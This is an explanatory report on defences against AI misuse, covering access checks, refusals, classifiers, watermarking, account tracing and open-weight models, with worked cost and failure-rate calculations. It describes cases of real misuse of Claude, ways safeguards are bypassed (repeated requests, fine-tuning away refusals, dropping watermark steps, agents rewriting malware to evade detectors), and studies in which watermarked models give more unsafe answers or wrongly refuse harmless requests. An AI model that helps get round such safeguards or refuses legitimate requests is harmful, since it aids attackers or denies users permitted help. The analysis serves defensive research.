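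Some of the people Anthropic caught misusing Claude were careless. Users in three Iranian propaganda operations hid their location with VPNs but repeatedly named their institutions and jobs in conversations with Claude. People who reveal less about themselves are presumably harder to find, so these cases can show how a defence failed or helped, but not how often it does.

### Real scientists with plausible requests

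None of the three defences works well when a user's identity is genuine and their dual-use request makes sense. Two of Anthropic's biology cases involved researchers in state-supported programmes who were designing or redesigning toxins, largely for medical purposes. The classifier let most of the work through by design, because it is meant to keep novices away from known weapons. Anthropic concluded that a classifier can't both allow the benefits of such research and prevent the harm. It now considers programmes for trusted users the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities.

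Vetting would help, but even an honest applicant may not know what the work is for. The Soviet Union's biological weapons programme, Biopreparat, employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science. A scientist in that position could pass an identity check and sincerely describe the project as harmless.

The provider would therefore have to judge the institution as well as the applicant, and the institution may be secretive. In one of the toxin cases, the researcher told Claude to keep the agents' identities vague in progress reports. Refusing everyone at suspect institutions would also block a lot of harmless work. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

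### Images that harm people even with a label

An intimate image made without a person's consent can humiliate that person even if every copy is labelled as fake. A watermark might help the victim prove that the image is generated or help the police find its source, but viewers have still seen it. Similarly, a stream of abuse aimed at a dissident is no less hurtful if a model wrote it.

In *Beyond Watermarks* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2024), Kevin Klyman and Renée DiResta argued that watermarking would solve neither this problem nor disinformation, though they expected it to reduce the volume of manipulative content by inconveniencing ordinary users. They also found little evidence that watermarks worked well when a model altered part of an existing photograph, which is how "nudify" apps make clothed people appear naked.

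A provider can train its own model to refuse to generate any nude images, and this works reasonably well. But all three defences depend on a developer who wants to prevent misuse, and the developer of a nudify app sells that misuse as a product. Anderljung and Hazell give DeepNude, an early app of this kind, as an example of a capability that society should prefer not to exist. Klyman and DiResta want governments to act against the images themselves and to hold platforms accountable for helping people generate sexual images of children.

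### Protecting the people and systems that misuse targets

Defences can also stop misuse after the output has left the model. In *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell recommend such defences where they are sufficient, because they usually interfere less with legitimate use. Narayanan and Kapoor favour defences such as email filters, which can examine the sender's address, the link and the number of recipients. The model may have had none of this information. Anderljung and Hazell's longer paper cites an estimate that people would encounter 300 times as much spam if companies did not invest in stopping it.

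Other targets have their own defences. A software company can patch a flaw so that attacks on it stop working, whichever model wrote them. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each sequence with those of known pathogens before shipping it. A social media platform can remove an intimate image and use a digital fingerprint of the file to block further uploads, whether or not a model made it.

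X appears to have suspended some of the fake accounts connected to the Chinese tariff campaign without OpenAI's help. A government website also acted in response to generated text. In 2019, a Harvard student used OpenAI's GPT-2 to submit 1,001 comments to a consultation on Idaho's Medicaid programme, and officials took them seriously until the student told them the comments were generated. The US government's main portal for public comments later added tests to keep automated submissions out.

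These defences can't always replace restrictions on a model. Anderljung and Hazell propose a way to judge when a restriction is worthwhile, by multiplying two ratios:

Value ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of legitimate uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average benefit of a legitimate use)

Targetedness ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of legitimate uses caught) × (average effect on a misuse ÷ average effect on a legitimate use)

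A restriction is worth having if it prevents more harm than the benefit it destroys. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one request in 10,000 is a misuse, and that a filter blocks 90% of misuses and 1% of legitimate requests. The filter is worth having if an average misuse does more than about 111 times as much harm as an average legitimate request does good. Help with a pandemic virus would easily exceed that threshold, while help with a misleading social media post might not. Watermarks can do well by this measure even if they prevent little harm, because they barely affect legitimate users.

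### When the later defences are slow or missing

Anderljung and Hazell think restrictions on models are most justified when the possible harm is very large and later measures would not be enough. Biology meets both conditions. In another of Anthropic's cases, a researcher planned experiments to adapt bird flu to mammals, and the research group probably already had physical samples of the virus. DNA screening can't stop a laboratory from altering a virus it already has, and it might miss a redesigned toxin that isn't on any list. If an altered virus escaped or somebody released it, the remaining defences would be vaccines and hospitals, after people had fallen ill.

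In that case, the safeguards did make a difference. Classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models robustly block this kind of work, so the researcher used two of its weakest models, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that these models provided mainly clerical help with data analysis and planning.

Patching and malware detection can be too slow. Some of the intruders in Anthropic's report broke into a system and took its data within two or three hours, while an organisation may need days to install a patch. The suspected Russian spies had AI agents watch for any security product that detected their malware, then rewrite the malware until the product no longer recognised it.

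Sometimes the institution that should protect people is itself responsible for the misuse. A social media company can remove a fake account, but nobody was going to moderate the pro-government radio station that the Russian mercenary company Wagner had created in the Central African Republic. In Mali, the later defence was the court order, but the surveillance platform's designer removed the check for one.

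## Do the defences strengthen or weaken one another?

Suppose, with invented numbers, that access checks turn away 80% of would-be misusers and the model refuses 95% of the rest. Out of 1,000 would-be misusers, 200 would get an account and 10 of those would get harmful help. With refusals alone, 50 would get harmful help, and with access checks alone, 200 would.

The 1% figure holds only if people who pass the checks are no better than anyone else at getting past a refusal. But someone who can get a convincing false identity or a stolen login probably also knows where to find a working jailbreak. If the 200 who get in are the skilled ones and refusals stop only half of them, 100 people succeed, or 10% of the original 1,000.

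### When defences fail together

Two defences fail independently if the failure of one doesn't change the chance that the other fails. The chance that both fail is then the product of their individual failure rates. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains this and criticises the common practice of recommending layers without calculating how much each one helps. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the example of ten safety techniques that each fail one time in ten. If the techniques were independent, they would all fail together once in ten billion times. If they always failed under the same conditions, they would all fail together one time in ten, and nine of them would add no protection.

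Most real pairs fall somewhere in between. For two layers that miss a share p₁ and p₂ of the same attacks, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the share that both miss as

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their failures, and 0 means no correlation. If each layer misses 10% and ρ is 0.4, both miss 4.6% of attacks, not the 1% that multiplication predicts. The second layer still stops more than half of what the first lets through, so it is useful, but a developer who simply multiplied would underestimate the risk by a factor of almost five.

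A weak defence can be worth more than a strong one if it fails for different reasons. Suppose refusals miss 10% of attacks. Adding a classifier that misses only 5% would reduce the total to 5% if all the attacks it misses also get past the refusals. Adding an identity check that misses 30% of attackers would reduce it to 3% if its failures are independent of the refusals' failures. Dung and Mai similarly think that research should often favour techniques whose failures don't overlap with those of existing ones, even if the new techniques fail more often.

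By this reasoning, access control complements refusals better than a second system that reads the same text would, because access control relies on facts outside the request. The two defences tend to fail together mainly because a skilled attacker is more likely to get past both.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested stacked safeguards and found that pairs of AI judges screening the actions of software agents missed the same cases far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. An AI judge and a fixed set of rules, by contrast, failed almost independently of each other.

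Alotaibi and Ahmed stacked seven safeguards around two small, older models and attacked the combined system. In every comparison precise enough to show a difference, the stack let through more attacks than predicted from separate tests of its layers. Much of the overlap in the layers' failures arose because some harmful requests were easier to get answered than others, whichever safeguard was in place. The stack also wrongly refused more than four-fifths of one set of harmless requests, compared with a predicted three-fifths. Current systems are much better than these, but their developers still need to test the whole system rather than just multiply the results for its parts.

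### What limiting attempts adds

The calculation at the start was based on one attempt per person. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and the attempts are independent, somebody who makes 20 attempts has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95^20), compared with 14% for somebody who makes three. Of the 200 people with accounts, about 128 would succeed with 20 attempts each and about 29 with three.

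Access control makes refusals more valuable by limiting how many attempts users can make and by keeping some people out. Refusals also help access control, because each one can alert the provider to a suspicious account. Blocks by classifiers can do the same. In one case, a classifier blocked a grant application, which led Anthropic to an unauthorised platform for life scientists.

Real attempts aren't independent. If a jailbreak always works on 5% of requests and never on the rest, retrying the same request doesn't help the attacker. But an attacker who buys a working jailbreak may need only one try.

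Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, measure the combined effect of the defences by how long it takes to get past them. Their hypothetical developer hires testers to get harmful requests past the refusals and classifiers. When a tester would have been banned, the developer tells them so and adds a penalty to their time, rather than banning them and leaving them to spend their time opening new accounts. A separate team sets the penalty by finding out how long it takes to get around the identity checks and open another account. The developer can then compare the total with the time an attacker might be willing to spend.

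Suppose an account is banned after three attempts and a replacement takes two days to get. Twenty attempts then require seven accounts, and the six replacements take 12 days. If anyone could open a new account in five minutes, the same bans would delay the attacker by half an hour.

A long delay also gives the provider time to repair the weakness. The developer that Clymer and colleagues describe updates its model and classifiers every 24 hours with newly found jailbreaks, so a jailbreak may stop working before the attacker has another account. But the calculation is for novices, defined as people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, whereas a foreign intelligence service could prepare a hundred accounts in advance.

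Developers can also deliberately weaken refusals for users who pass access checks. A programme such as Trusted Access for Cyber offers its most trusted customers a model trained to refuse less, so a dishonest person who passes the checks is also refused less often. This can still be worthwhile if the checks are strict enough. If vetting admitted one in 100 dishonest applicants and the permissive model refused them only 5% of the time, just under 1% of dishonest applicants would succeed, about the same as in the first example. The vetting would have to be 20 times as strict to make up for the lost refusals.

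### Watermarks and refusals

Watermarking affects how a model chooses its words, so it could also affect whether the model refuses a request. Verma, Phan and Trivedi (2025) tested this in *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* by comparing watermarked and unwatermarked answers from seven models with 1.5 to 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model's weights). They used two watermarks, Kirchenbauer and colleagues' green-list scheme and the Gumbel method.

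The models answered 3,819 harmful prompts and 680 harmless ones that can sound harmful. They also answered questions from TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness. The results differed between models, and two of them moved in opposite directions:

| Change after watermarking | Green-list mark | Gumbel mark |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini, harmless requests refused | +14.2% | +43.5% |
| Qwen2-7B, harmless requests refused | −7.0% | −9.1% |
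| Qwen2-7B, unsafe answers | +1.2% | +3.9% |

The paper doesn't specify whether these figures are percentage points or relative changes. Without a watermark, Phi-3-Mini refused roughly 100 of the 680 harmless requests. A relative rise of 43.5% would mean about 44 more refusals, while a rise of 43.5 percentage points would mean about 296 more.

Phi-3-Mini also gave fewer unsafe answers with the green-list watermark, but Verma and colleagues attribute this to general caution, not to better recognition of harm. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B refused about as many harmless requests as before but gave more unsafe answers. When asked how to get a credit card in a dog's name, the Llama model without the watermark explained why this was unlikely to work. With the green-list watermark, it began listing the requirements, starting with a valid identification number for the dog.

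Watermarking also affected larger models. Mistral-Small-24B and Gemma-27B gave more unsafe answers with either watermark, while Qwen2.5-14B became overcautious with the green-list watermark. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, the green-list watermark's effect on safety shrank as the models grew, but the Gumbel watermark's effect increased. Truthfulness fell substantially in Mistral-Small-24B and hardly at all in the other two large models.

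A general loss of writing quality doesn't seem to explain the changes. Verma and colleagues generated several watermarked answers to each prompt and kept the one with the most natural wording, measured by how predictable it was to the model, but this did not reliably restore safety. They also found that stronger watermarks did more damage, and that the damage became appreciable at temperatures above 0.6, where a higher temperature means the model chooses words more randomly. Their main tests used a temperature of 1, while they put the typical setting for a deployed model at about 0.7.

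### How a watermark could change a refusal

The green-list scheme does not account for the meaning of words, so it can favour a word that begins a harmful answer over one that begins a refusal. Suppose a model's reply to a harmful request would begin with a single-token refusal 90% of the time and a single-token compliant opening otherwise. With a green-list bonus of 2, the chance of compliance rises from 10% to 45% if only the compliant opening is green. It falls to 1.5% if only the refusal is green, and stays at 10% if both or neither are green.

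Averaged over all possible lists, the chance of compliance rises from 10% to about 15%. The chance of wrongly refusing a harmless request would rise by the same amount if it also started at 10%. The bonus pushes uncertain choices towards even odds, so it can make a model less safe on some requests and less helpful on others. Verma and colleagues suggest that which effect occurs depends on how each model divides text into tokens and which words its refusals rely on.

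The result for the Gumbel mark is more surprising, because that method preserves the model's probabilities on average over many keys. But a provider may use only one key. In the same example, the average compliance rate over the keys would still be 10%, but one key in ten would make the model comply every time and the other nine would make it refuse every time.

In a chat, the text immediately before an answer is usually the same marker that opens the model's turn. If the watermarking software computes its keyed numbers from only those few tokens, every answer starts with the same numbers. A bad key then favours the same opening words in every conversation, and its effects on those words don't average out over many requests as they would if the numbers changed each time. The opening words matter a lot because, according to research cited by Alotaibi and Ahmed, a model's safety behaviour is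 concentrated there.

This explanation is possible, but the study does not establish it. Verma and colleagues say more generally that the Gumbel watermark constrains the randomness of sampling and so changes how an answer develops. Repeating their tests with many keys would show how much of the change came from one unlucky key. A provider can reduce this risk by rotating keys, as Mistral does to keep answers varied.

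### Choosing the best of several marked answers

Verma and colleagues' remedy is to generate two to four watermarked answers and give the user the best one. A separate model, trained on human preferences, scores the answers for qualities such as safety and helpfulness. When it chose from four answers, truthfulness matched or exceeded that of single unwatermarked answers, and unsafe answers fell in all the models. A second scoring model gave similar results, except that Phi-3-Mini wrongly refused slightly more often with the green-list watermark.

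The watermark was about as easy to detect after the remedy as before. When Llama used the green-list mark, the detector missed 6.5% of marked texts before and 6.4% after. With the Gumbel mark, the miss rate rose from 2.5% to 3.3%.

Generating more answers brings diminishing returns. If the scores follow a bell curve, the paper's estimate of the gain from choosing among *n* answers grows in proportion to √(log n), so four answers give about 41% more gain than two, and eight give about 22% more than four.

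With a fixed key, the Gumbel method would produce the same answer every time, so it needs a change before the remedy can work. Verma and colleagues add another random draw at each token, which means the method no longer preserves the model's probabilities exactly. In a choice between two tokens, one that should appear 90% of the time appears about 82% of the time.

Choosing the best of four answers would probably improve a model without a watermark too, so the remedy may compensate for the watermark's harm without removing it. Comparing the best of four watermarked answers with the best of four unwatermarked ones would show how much harm remains. The remedy also requires the model to generate four answers for each one shown, although a service can produce them in parallel. The user can't watch the chosen answer appear word by word, because all four must be complete before the scoring model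 can choose one.

### Does this happen in current frontier models?

Nobody has established that watermarking makes unsafe answers more likely in commercial services. No independent replication of the study seems to have appeared, and it did not test the largest commercial models or the watermarks they now use. Those services also run safety classifiers, which might catch an unsafe answer that the watermark had made more likely.

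*Watermarking* (2026) reports that Google compared user ratings for marked and unmarked Gemini answers across about 20 million live responses. The comparison doesn't settle the question either, because a user who gets help with a fraud may well give the answer a thumbs-up.

*Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) tested the open-source version of SynthID-Text on two open-weight models. In ordinary prose, the watermark made no more difference than changing the random numbers used to generate the text. In code, it reduced correctness by three percentage points on one model and had no measurable effect on the other. These results make a large loss of quality less likely, but they don't cover refusals.

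Outsiders can't test whether watermarking changes how often Claude or Gemini gives unsafe answers, because neither company has released matching answers with the watermark on and off. Nemecek and colleagues want providers to release such answers. A developer could run its existing refusal tests with and without the watermark, using several watermark keys. It would need about 8,000 requests in each condition to have a good chance of detecting a rise in unsafe answers from 5% to 6%.

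### Why predictable answers carry weaker marks

Alignment training could weaken a watermark if it made the model's answers more predictable. A watermark depends on the model having different words to choose between, and a model trained to give one approved answer in one approved style has fewer such choices.

The Gumbel method's formula shows how quickly the signal fades. Take a simple detector that averages the keyed numbers of the chosen tokens, and suppose that every token is a choice between two options. The table gives the length of text at which the average marked passage reaches a score of 4:

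| Model's odds between the two options | Tokens needed |
|---|---|
| 50–50 | 48 |
| 90–10 | About 320 |
| 99–1 | About 24,000 |

Better detectors need less text, and real writing mixes predictable word choices with less predictable ones, but watermarks are still harder to detect in predictable text. A stock refusal would carry very little watermark signal, which hardly matters because nobody needs to trace a refusal. A weak signal would matter more if alignment training also made marketing emails and news articles predictable, since people can use those to deceive.

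It is unclear whether alignment training has this effect in current models. Refusals often follow a formula, but a model can learn to refuse malware requests without losing variety in its other answers. A developer could check by measuring how predictable its model's ordinary answers are before and after the training.

The provider could compensate with a stronger watermark. *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025) describes two versions of SynthID-Text. One marks every token. The other leaves a token unmarked when the sequence of tokens before it has already appeared, which produces somewhat better text but a weaker signal. A stronger watermark may also interfere more with the model's behaviour, as it did in Verma and colleagues' tests.

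### Tracing a text to an account

When a watermark identifies only the model, finding the user depends on matching the text against the provider's logs. This fails if the provider kept no logs or the fraudster changed the text too much.

A multi-bit watermark could carry the account number. A bit is a 0 or a 1, and 30 bits can number just over a billion accounts. *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once* (Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues, 2026) introduces a scheme that spreads the whole number across the text. For each bit, the software divides the vocabulary randomly in two and favours one half if the bit is 1 and the other half if it is 0. A token's score is the number of bits it matches, and the software makes high-scoring tokens more likely. The detector recreates the divisions and determines each bit by a majority vote over all the tokens. Gloaguen and colleagues tested numbers of up to 64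 bits.

A watermark that carries an account number could also include the time of the request, which would help an investigator find the right entry in the account's records. Identity checks make the watermark more useful, because an account number that leads to a verified person is much better evidence than one that leads to a disposable email address.

A provider could also trace users by giving each customer a separate key and checking which one matches a text, without putting a number in the text. Nemecek and colleagues point out that no outside test could distinguish this from a single shared key. So only an independent audit of how Anthropic assigns its keys could confirm the company's statement that its watermark doesn't identify customers.

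### What tracing costs in privacy

An identifying watermark would put every user's account number into their text, including text that has nothing to do with misuse. A government could order a provider to decode an anonymous leaflet and name the customer who wrote it. An employer with access to the detector might identify who wrote a leaked complaint, if it could easily match account numbers to staff.

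If the watermark contained a customer number, the provider could trace a published text to a customer even under zero data retention. It would delete the conversation, but it would still need a list of customers for billing, and it could look up the number there. People who chose zero data retention for privacy would lose much of its protection.

The provider could limit this by requiring a court order for each search, and by regularly replacing the numbers and destroying the old lists. But the watermark couldn't then be used to trace a fraud discovered after the relevant list was destroyed. Careful offenders could also reword the text, so the people easiest to trace would be those who didn't know about the watermark or had no reason to hide.

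### When the mark points to the wrong person

Searching for a user among many accounts produces more false matches than checking for one watermark. If each of a million customers has a separate key, and each key has a false-positive rate of 32 in a million, an unmarked text would match about 32 customers by chance. To reduce the expected number of false matches to 0.001, the provider would have to raise the detection threshold from a z-score of 4 to about 6. With the green-list scheme, detection would then require about 2.25 times as much text.

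A multi-bit decoder has a related problem, because a majority vote produces a number even when the text has no watermark. If a provider assigned 32-bit numbers to a billion accounts, a random number would belong to a real customer about 23% of the time. Gloaguen and colleagues criticise earlier research for testing decoders only on text already known to be watermarked. Their scheme gives a confidence level for each bit, so an investigator can see which bits are unreliable. If ten bits remain uncertain, the result fits up to 1,024 accounts, and the provider should not treat the most likely one as a confirmed match.

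Even when a watermark carries no account number, its error rate depends on the detector and the text. In one small test, *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* found that an open-source SynthID-Text setup flagged 10 of 184 paraphrased human texts (5.4%). That rate is far too high for accusing individuals, though it isn't the rate for Google's own system. *TextSeal* (2026) warns that a false positive can amount to a wrongful accusation, and it uses a score whose chance distribution is known instead of a detector trained on examples. *Watermarking* proposes separate limits for wrongly attributing a text to a model and wrongly ruling the model out. A court could then require a very low rate of false attribution and accept more missed texts.

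Providers can catch some false watermark matches by checking account records. If a watermark points to a customer whose logs contain no similar text, the provider has good reason to doubt the match. The case against the account is much stronger if the logs show that it generated a fraudulent letter an hour before the fraudster sent it.

Even when a watermark and the provider's logs both point to the same account, the account holder may be innocent. A customer might have written an ordinary letter that somebody else copied and used in a fraud. Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used a victim's stolen API key, so an identifying watermark and the provider's logs would both have pointed to the victim.

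## What is left when an attacker can use an open-weight model?

A fraudster who downloads an open-weight model and runs it on a private computer never signs up with the developer, and nobody logs the requests, so investigators have no account to trace a text to.

### What happens to each defence

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, explains what developers give up when they publish weights. They can no longer monitor users, ban them, run classifiers on every request, fix a safeguard when someone finds a flaw in it, or withdraw the model. A company that hosts an open model for paying customers can add its own accounts and filters, but an attacker doesn't have to use that company.

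Developers can still control access before they publish a model's weights. In August 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai gave its GLM-5.3 model only to selected security partners, who used it in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). This gave the partners a few weeks' head start, but the programme could no longer restrict access once the weights were public, by late September.

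Trained refusals are part of the weights, so an attacker who downloads the model gets them too. But the attacker can also train them away, which AISI says is often easy. In research that Bengio and colleagues cite, fewer than 100 examples were enough to reverse unlearning. That result is discouraging even though it doesn't measure refusals, because unlearning goes further than teaching a model not to share what it knows.

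Most attackers don't have to do this work, because one person can alter a model and upload the result for others to use. Bengio and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned many open-weight models to try to disable their safeguards or make them better at harmful tasks.

Attackers can misuse some open-weight models without altering them. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused one of AISI's cybersecurity tasks, the testers got it to comply by repeating the request a few times. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai. However, AISI has no such interest and also found that safeguards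 on recent open models barely hindered its testing.

Watermarks of the kind that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic use are the easiest defence to remove. The green-list bonus, the Gumbel method and SynthID-Text's tournament are all steps in the software that picks each token from the model's probabilities. People who run a model themselves choose that software, so they can leave out the watermarking step, as *MarkTune* (Zhao, Wu and Block, 2025) points out. The text then has no watermark for them to remove by paraphrasing.

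### Altered image models and child abuse imagery

The clearest harm so far is AI-generated sexual images of children. According to Bengio and colleagues, modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making them.

Offenders avoid a closed image generator's refusals by using an open-weight model that somebody has altered, and banning them from a closed service doesn't affect the copy on their own computers. A watermark might help police separate generated images from photographs of children who need rescuing, but only if the offender left the watermarking switched on.

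### How far behind are open models?

Open models are now months behind closed ones. If the gap were many years, their missing safeguards would matter less for the most dangerous tasks. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared models on an index of general ability and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached each open model's score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was at a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

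The lag grows until a better open-weight model is released. It was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November. From January to May 2026, it averaged about four months on a different index, kept by the research group Epoch AI.

Scores on public tests may overstate open models' abilities, because developers can train on the questions, deliberately or by accident. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4–6 months where the questions were public but 8–10 months where they were private. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, so the lag behind the strongest existing models is probably longer.

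In July, AISI found that open models were 4–7 months behind closed ones at cyberattacks, down from 6–10 months through most of 2025. The best open model it tested was GLM-5.2. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model less than seven months older. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, also judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open model for cyber work at its release, though significantly weaker than the best closed American models.

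GLM-5.3 came next. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts it 6–7 months behind the closed frontier. That estimate, from October, uses different tests from AISI's, so comparing the two estimates doesn't show that the gap has widened.

AISI describes the six-month lag between closed and open models as a window in which defenders can prepare, and that is enough time to patch a lot of software. When a closed model refuses to help with a new kind of attack, it delays the attackers, who can try again with an open model later in the year and may pay less. AISI estimated that a long attempt at its simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model didn't get as far.

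The window can also close for a particular piece of software before its users can act. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October experiment with Firefox, whose developers publish repairs to the browser's code before the update reaches users. GLM-5.3 turned those repairs into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The attacks only required a user to click a link.

For many other kinds of misuse, the lag doesn't matter. A fraudster can write phishing emails without even the best model of 2024, so closed models' safeguards can't delay one who is content to use an open model that has been available for years.

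### When would a propagandist switch?

Even when an open model would do the job, some people keep using closed ones because they are better or more convenient. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) works out how much monitoring a propagandist would tolerate before switching to an open model. The analysis is theoretical. It takes wages from reports on Russian propaganda operations between 2014 and 2022, and computing costs from what OpenAI and another company charged in 2023. These figures are out of date, but the reasoning still holds with other prices.

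The propagandist in the model needs short social media posts. An AI model generates them, and a worker checks each one and throws out those that are no use. The costs depend on these quantities:

- w is the worker's hourly wage.
- L is the number of posts the worker could write by hand in an hour.
- α is how many times faster the worker can generate and check a post than write one.
- IC is the inference cost, the price of the computing power for one output.
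- p₁ is the share of the monitored model's outputs that are usable.
- p₂ is the same share for the open model.
- λ is the chance that any one output leads the provider to detect the misuse.
- P is what each detection costs the propagandist, mainly the working time needed to get back in with a new account.

Generating and checking one output costs w/(αL) + IC. Some outputs are useless, so a usable post from the open model costs that sum divided by p₂. With the monitored model, each output also carries an average penalty of Pλ, so a usable post costs the larger sum, w/(αL) + IC + Pλ, divided by p₁. The propagandist stays with the monitored model while it is the cheaper of the two, which rearranges to

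Pλ < (w/(αL) + IC)(p₁ − p₂)/p₂

Suppose that generating and checking an output costs $0.10, about the average for Musser's ranges, and that 90% of the monitored model's outputs and 80% of the open model's are usable. The right-hand side is then $0.10 × 0.1/0.8, or 1.25 cents. Musser assumes that each detection uses up between half an hour and two hours of a worker's time, worth $6.84 on average. Dividing 1.25 cents by $6.84 gives a switching point of about 0.18%, so the propagandist does better with the open model if the provider detects the misuse more often than about once in 550 outputs.

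| How the propagandist gets posts | Cost of one usable post |
|---|---|
| Monitored model, no detections | 11.1 cents |
| Monitored model, 0.1% of outputs detected | 11.9 cents |
| Open model | 12.5 cents |
| Monitored model, 0.5% of outputs detected | 14.9 cents |
| Workers write everything by hand | About 44 cents |

If the open model is as good as the monitored one, p₁ − p₂ is zero and so is the switching point. Any monitoring then makes the open model the better choice for the attacker, if we ignore the cost of setting it up.

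When the switching point is low, the provider can drive the propagandist away without catching many outputs. But the propagandist carries on with an open model and pays at most 1.4 cents more per post, or about $139,000 over 10 million posts. With no open model available, the same propagandist would stay until the provider detected about 4.3% of outputs, and would then have to go back to writing by hand at four times the cost.

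### Where the defences enter the calculation

Alignment training lowers p₁. If the closed model refused one in nine of the outputs that the propagandist could have used, p₁ would fall from 0.9 to 0.8 and the closed model would lose its advantage. Even better refusals would not raise the propagandist's costs any further. The open model's developer can lower p₂ the same way, but only until somebody fine-tunes the refusals out. Musser considers a propagandist who could spend $600 fine-tuning an open model to match a monitored one that detected 0.1% of outputs. The fine-tuning would pay for itself in any campaign of more than about 130,000 posts (95% interval: 38,000 to 420,000).

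Access controls work by raising Pλ. Logs and account reviews raise λ, and identity checks raise P by making a new account harder to get. If replacing a verified account cost $200 instead of $6.84, the propagandist would switch to an open-weight model once the provider detected one output in 16,000. Switching would still cost an extra 1.4 cents a post, however strict the checks became.

Watermarks don't appear in Musser's formula, which models only the cost of producing posts. They make posts less valuable without making them more expensive to produce. One could include watermarks by counting a post as usable only if it stays online. If social media platforms removed one in nine of the closed model's marked posts, p₁ would again fall to 0.8, and the propagandist would have a reason to use an open model that doesn't watermark its output.

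Musser estimates that for a campaign of 10 million posts, a model with 75% usable outputs and no controls would save a propagandist $3 million compared with writing by hand. The 95% interval is wide, from $430,000 to $9.4 million, mostly because wages and working speeds are uncertain. If an open model with 70% usable outputs exists, monitoring the better model can impose at most $740,000 in costs on the propagandist, with an interval of $44,000 to $3.0 million.

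The $740,000 figure looks too high. With those success rates and a cost of $0.10 per output, the inequality gives a maximum of about $95,000. Elsewhere in the paper, Musser puts the maximum below $250,000 when both models are more than 50% reliable and the open model is 90% as good as the other. By any of these figures, the propagandist keeps most of the savings.

Newer models probably weaken closed providers' position. If a model writes posts that nobody needs to check, the wage term drops out and only the computing cost remains. At one cent per output, the switching point in the example falls from 0.18% to 0.018%.

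But real propagandists don't always choose the cheapest option. Musser points out that Russian operations were slow to adopt faked video after the technology became available, and suggests that ease of use may matter more to propagandists than what a tool can do. The operators whom OpenAI and Anthropic caught in 2026 used ChatGPT or Claude even though they could have run open models. Monitoring works on people like them as long as they find switching too much trouble. A refusal or an early ban might even put some of them off AI models altogether.

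### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Since nobody can supervise a downloaded model, any lasting protection has to be in the weights. One approach is to remove dangerous material from the training data. Fine-tuning can restore knowledge that later training has suppressed, but an attacker has to supply any knowledge the model never learned.

Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that filtering training data protects open-weight models more robustly than methods applied after training. Filtering seems to work better against complex harms, such as helping to develop weapons, than against simple ones, such as offensive text. That makes sense, because a model can learn insults from almost any source, while weapons development takes a lot of specialised knowledge found in fewer documents.

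The training sets of leading models are so large that developers can't be sure they have found every dangerous document to filter out. Filtering also removes knowledge that honest users want. A developer might accept losing most information about enhancing viruses, but attacking software takes largely the same knowledge as writing and repairing it, and few companies would sell a model that was bad at programming. So filtering is promising against biological weapons but much less so against hacking, where the open models of 2026 are already strong.

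An attacker who has the missing papers can also paste them into the conversation. Filtering therefore works best against novices, who wouldn't know which papers to look for.

### Making safeguards harder to remove

Researchers have also tried to train models so that harmful fine-tuning fails or takes much more work. Some versions of unlearning have this aim. Another method changes the model's internal representation of a concept, for instance by removing "violence" or "abuse". Bengio and colleagues report that people with the skill to fine-tune a model can often reverse these changes too, and in November 2025 they called the technical protections for open-weight models immature.

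Tamper resistance has to withstand more than a closed model's refusals do. Each attempt to attack a closed model risks a ban, and the provider may fix the weakness overnight. An attacker with a copy of the weights can try a thousand fine-tuning recipes in private on a model that never changes, and has to succeed only once. A method that increased the work from an afternoon to several months would still be useful against most criminals, but it would do little against an intelligence service or anyone who could wait for a more skilled person to publish an altered copy.

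### A watermark in the weights

Musser thought in 2023 that watermarks able to survive fine-tuning could be valuable if propagandists moved to altered open models. MarkTune, a recent attempt at such a watermark, builds on the earlier GaussMark method, which adds a little random noise to some of the model's weights. The noise is the secret key. It slightly changes which words the model is likely to produce, so the mark appears in the text whatever software the user runs the model with.

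To check a text, the detector takes the original model, without the noise, and calculates how each of the selected weights would have to change to make the text more likely. This list of changes is called a gradient. If the noisy model wrote the text, the gradient tends to point in the same direction as the noise. The detector measures the match with

ψ = ⟨ξ, g⟩ / (σ‖g‖)

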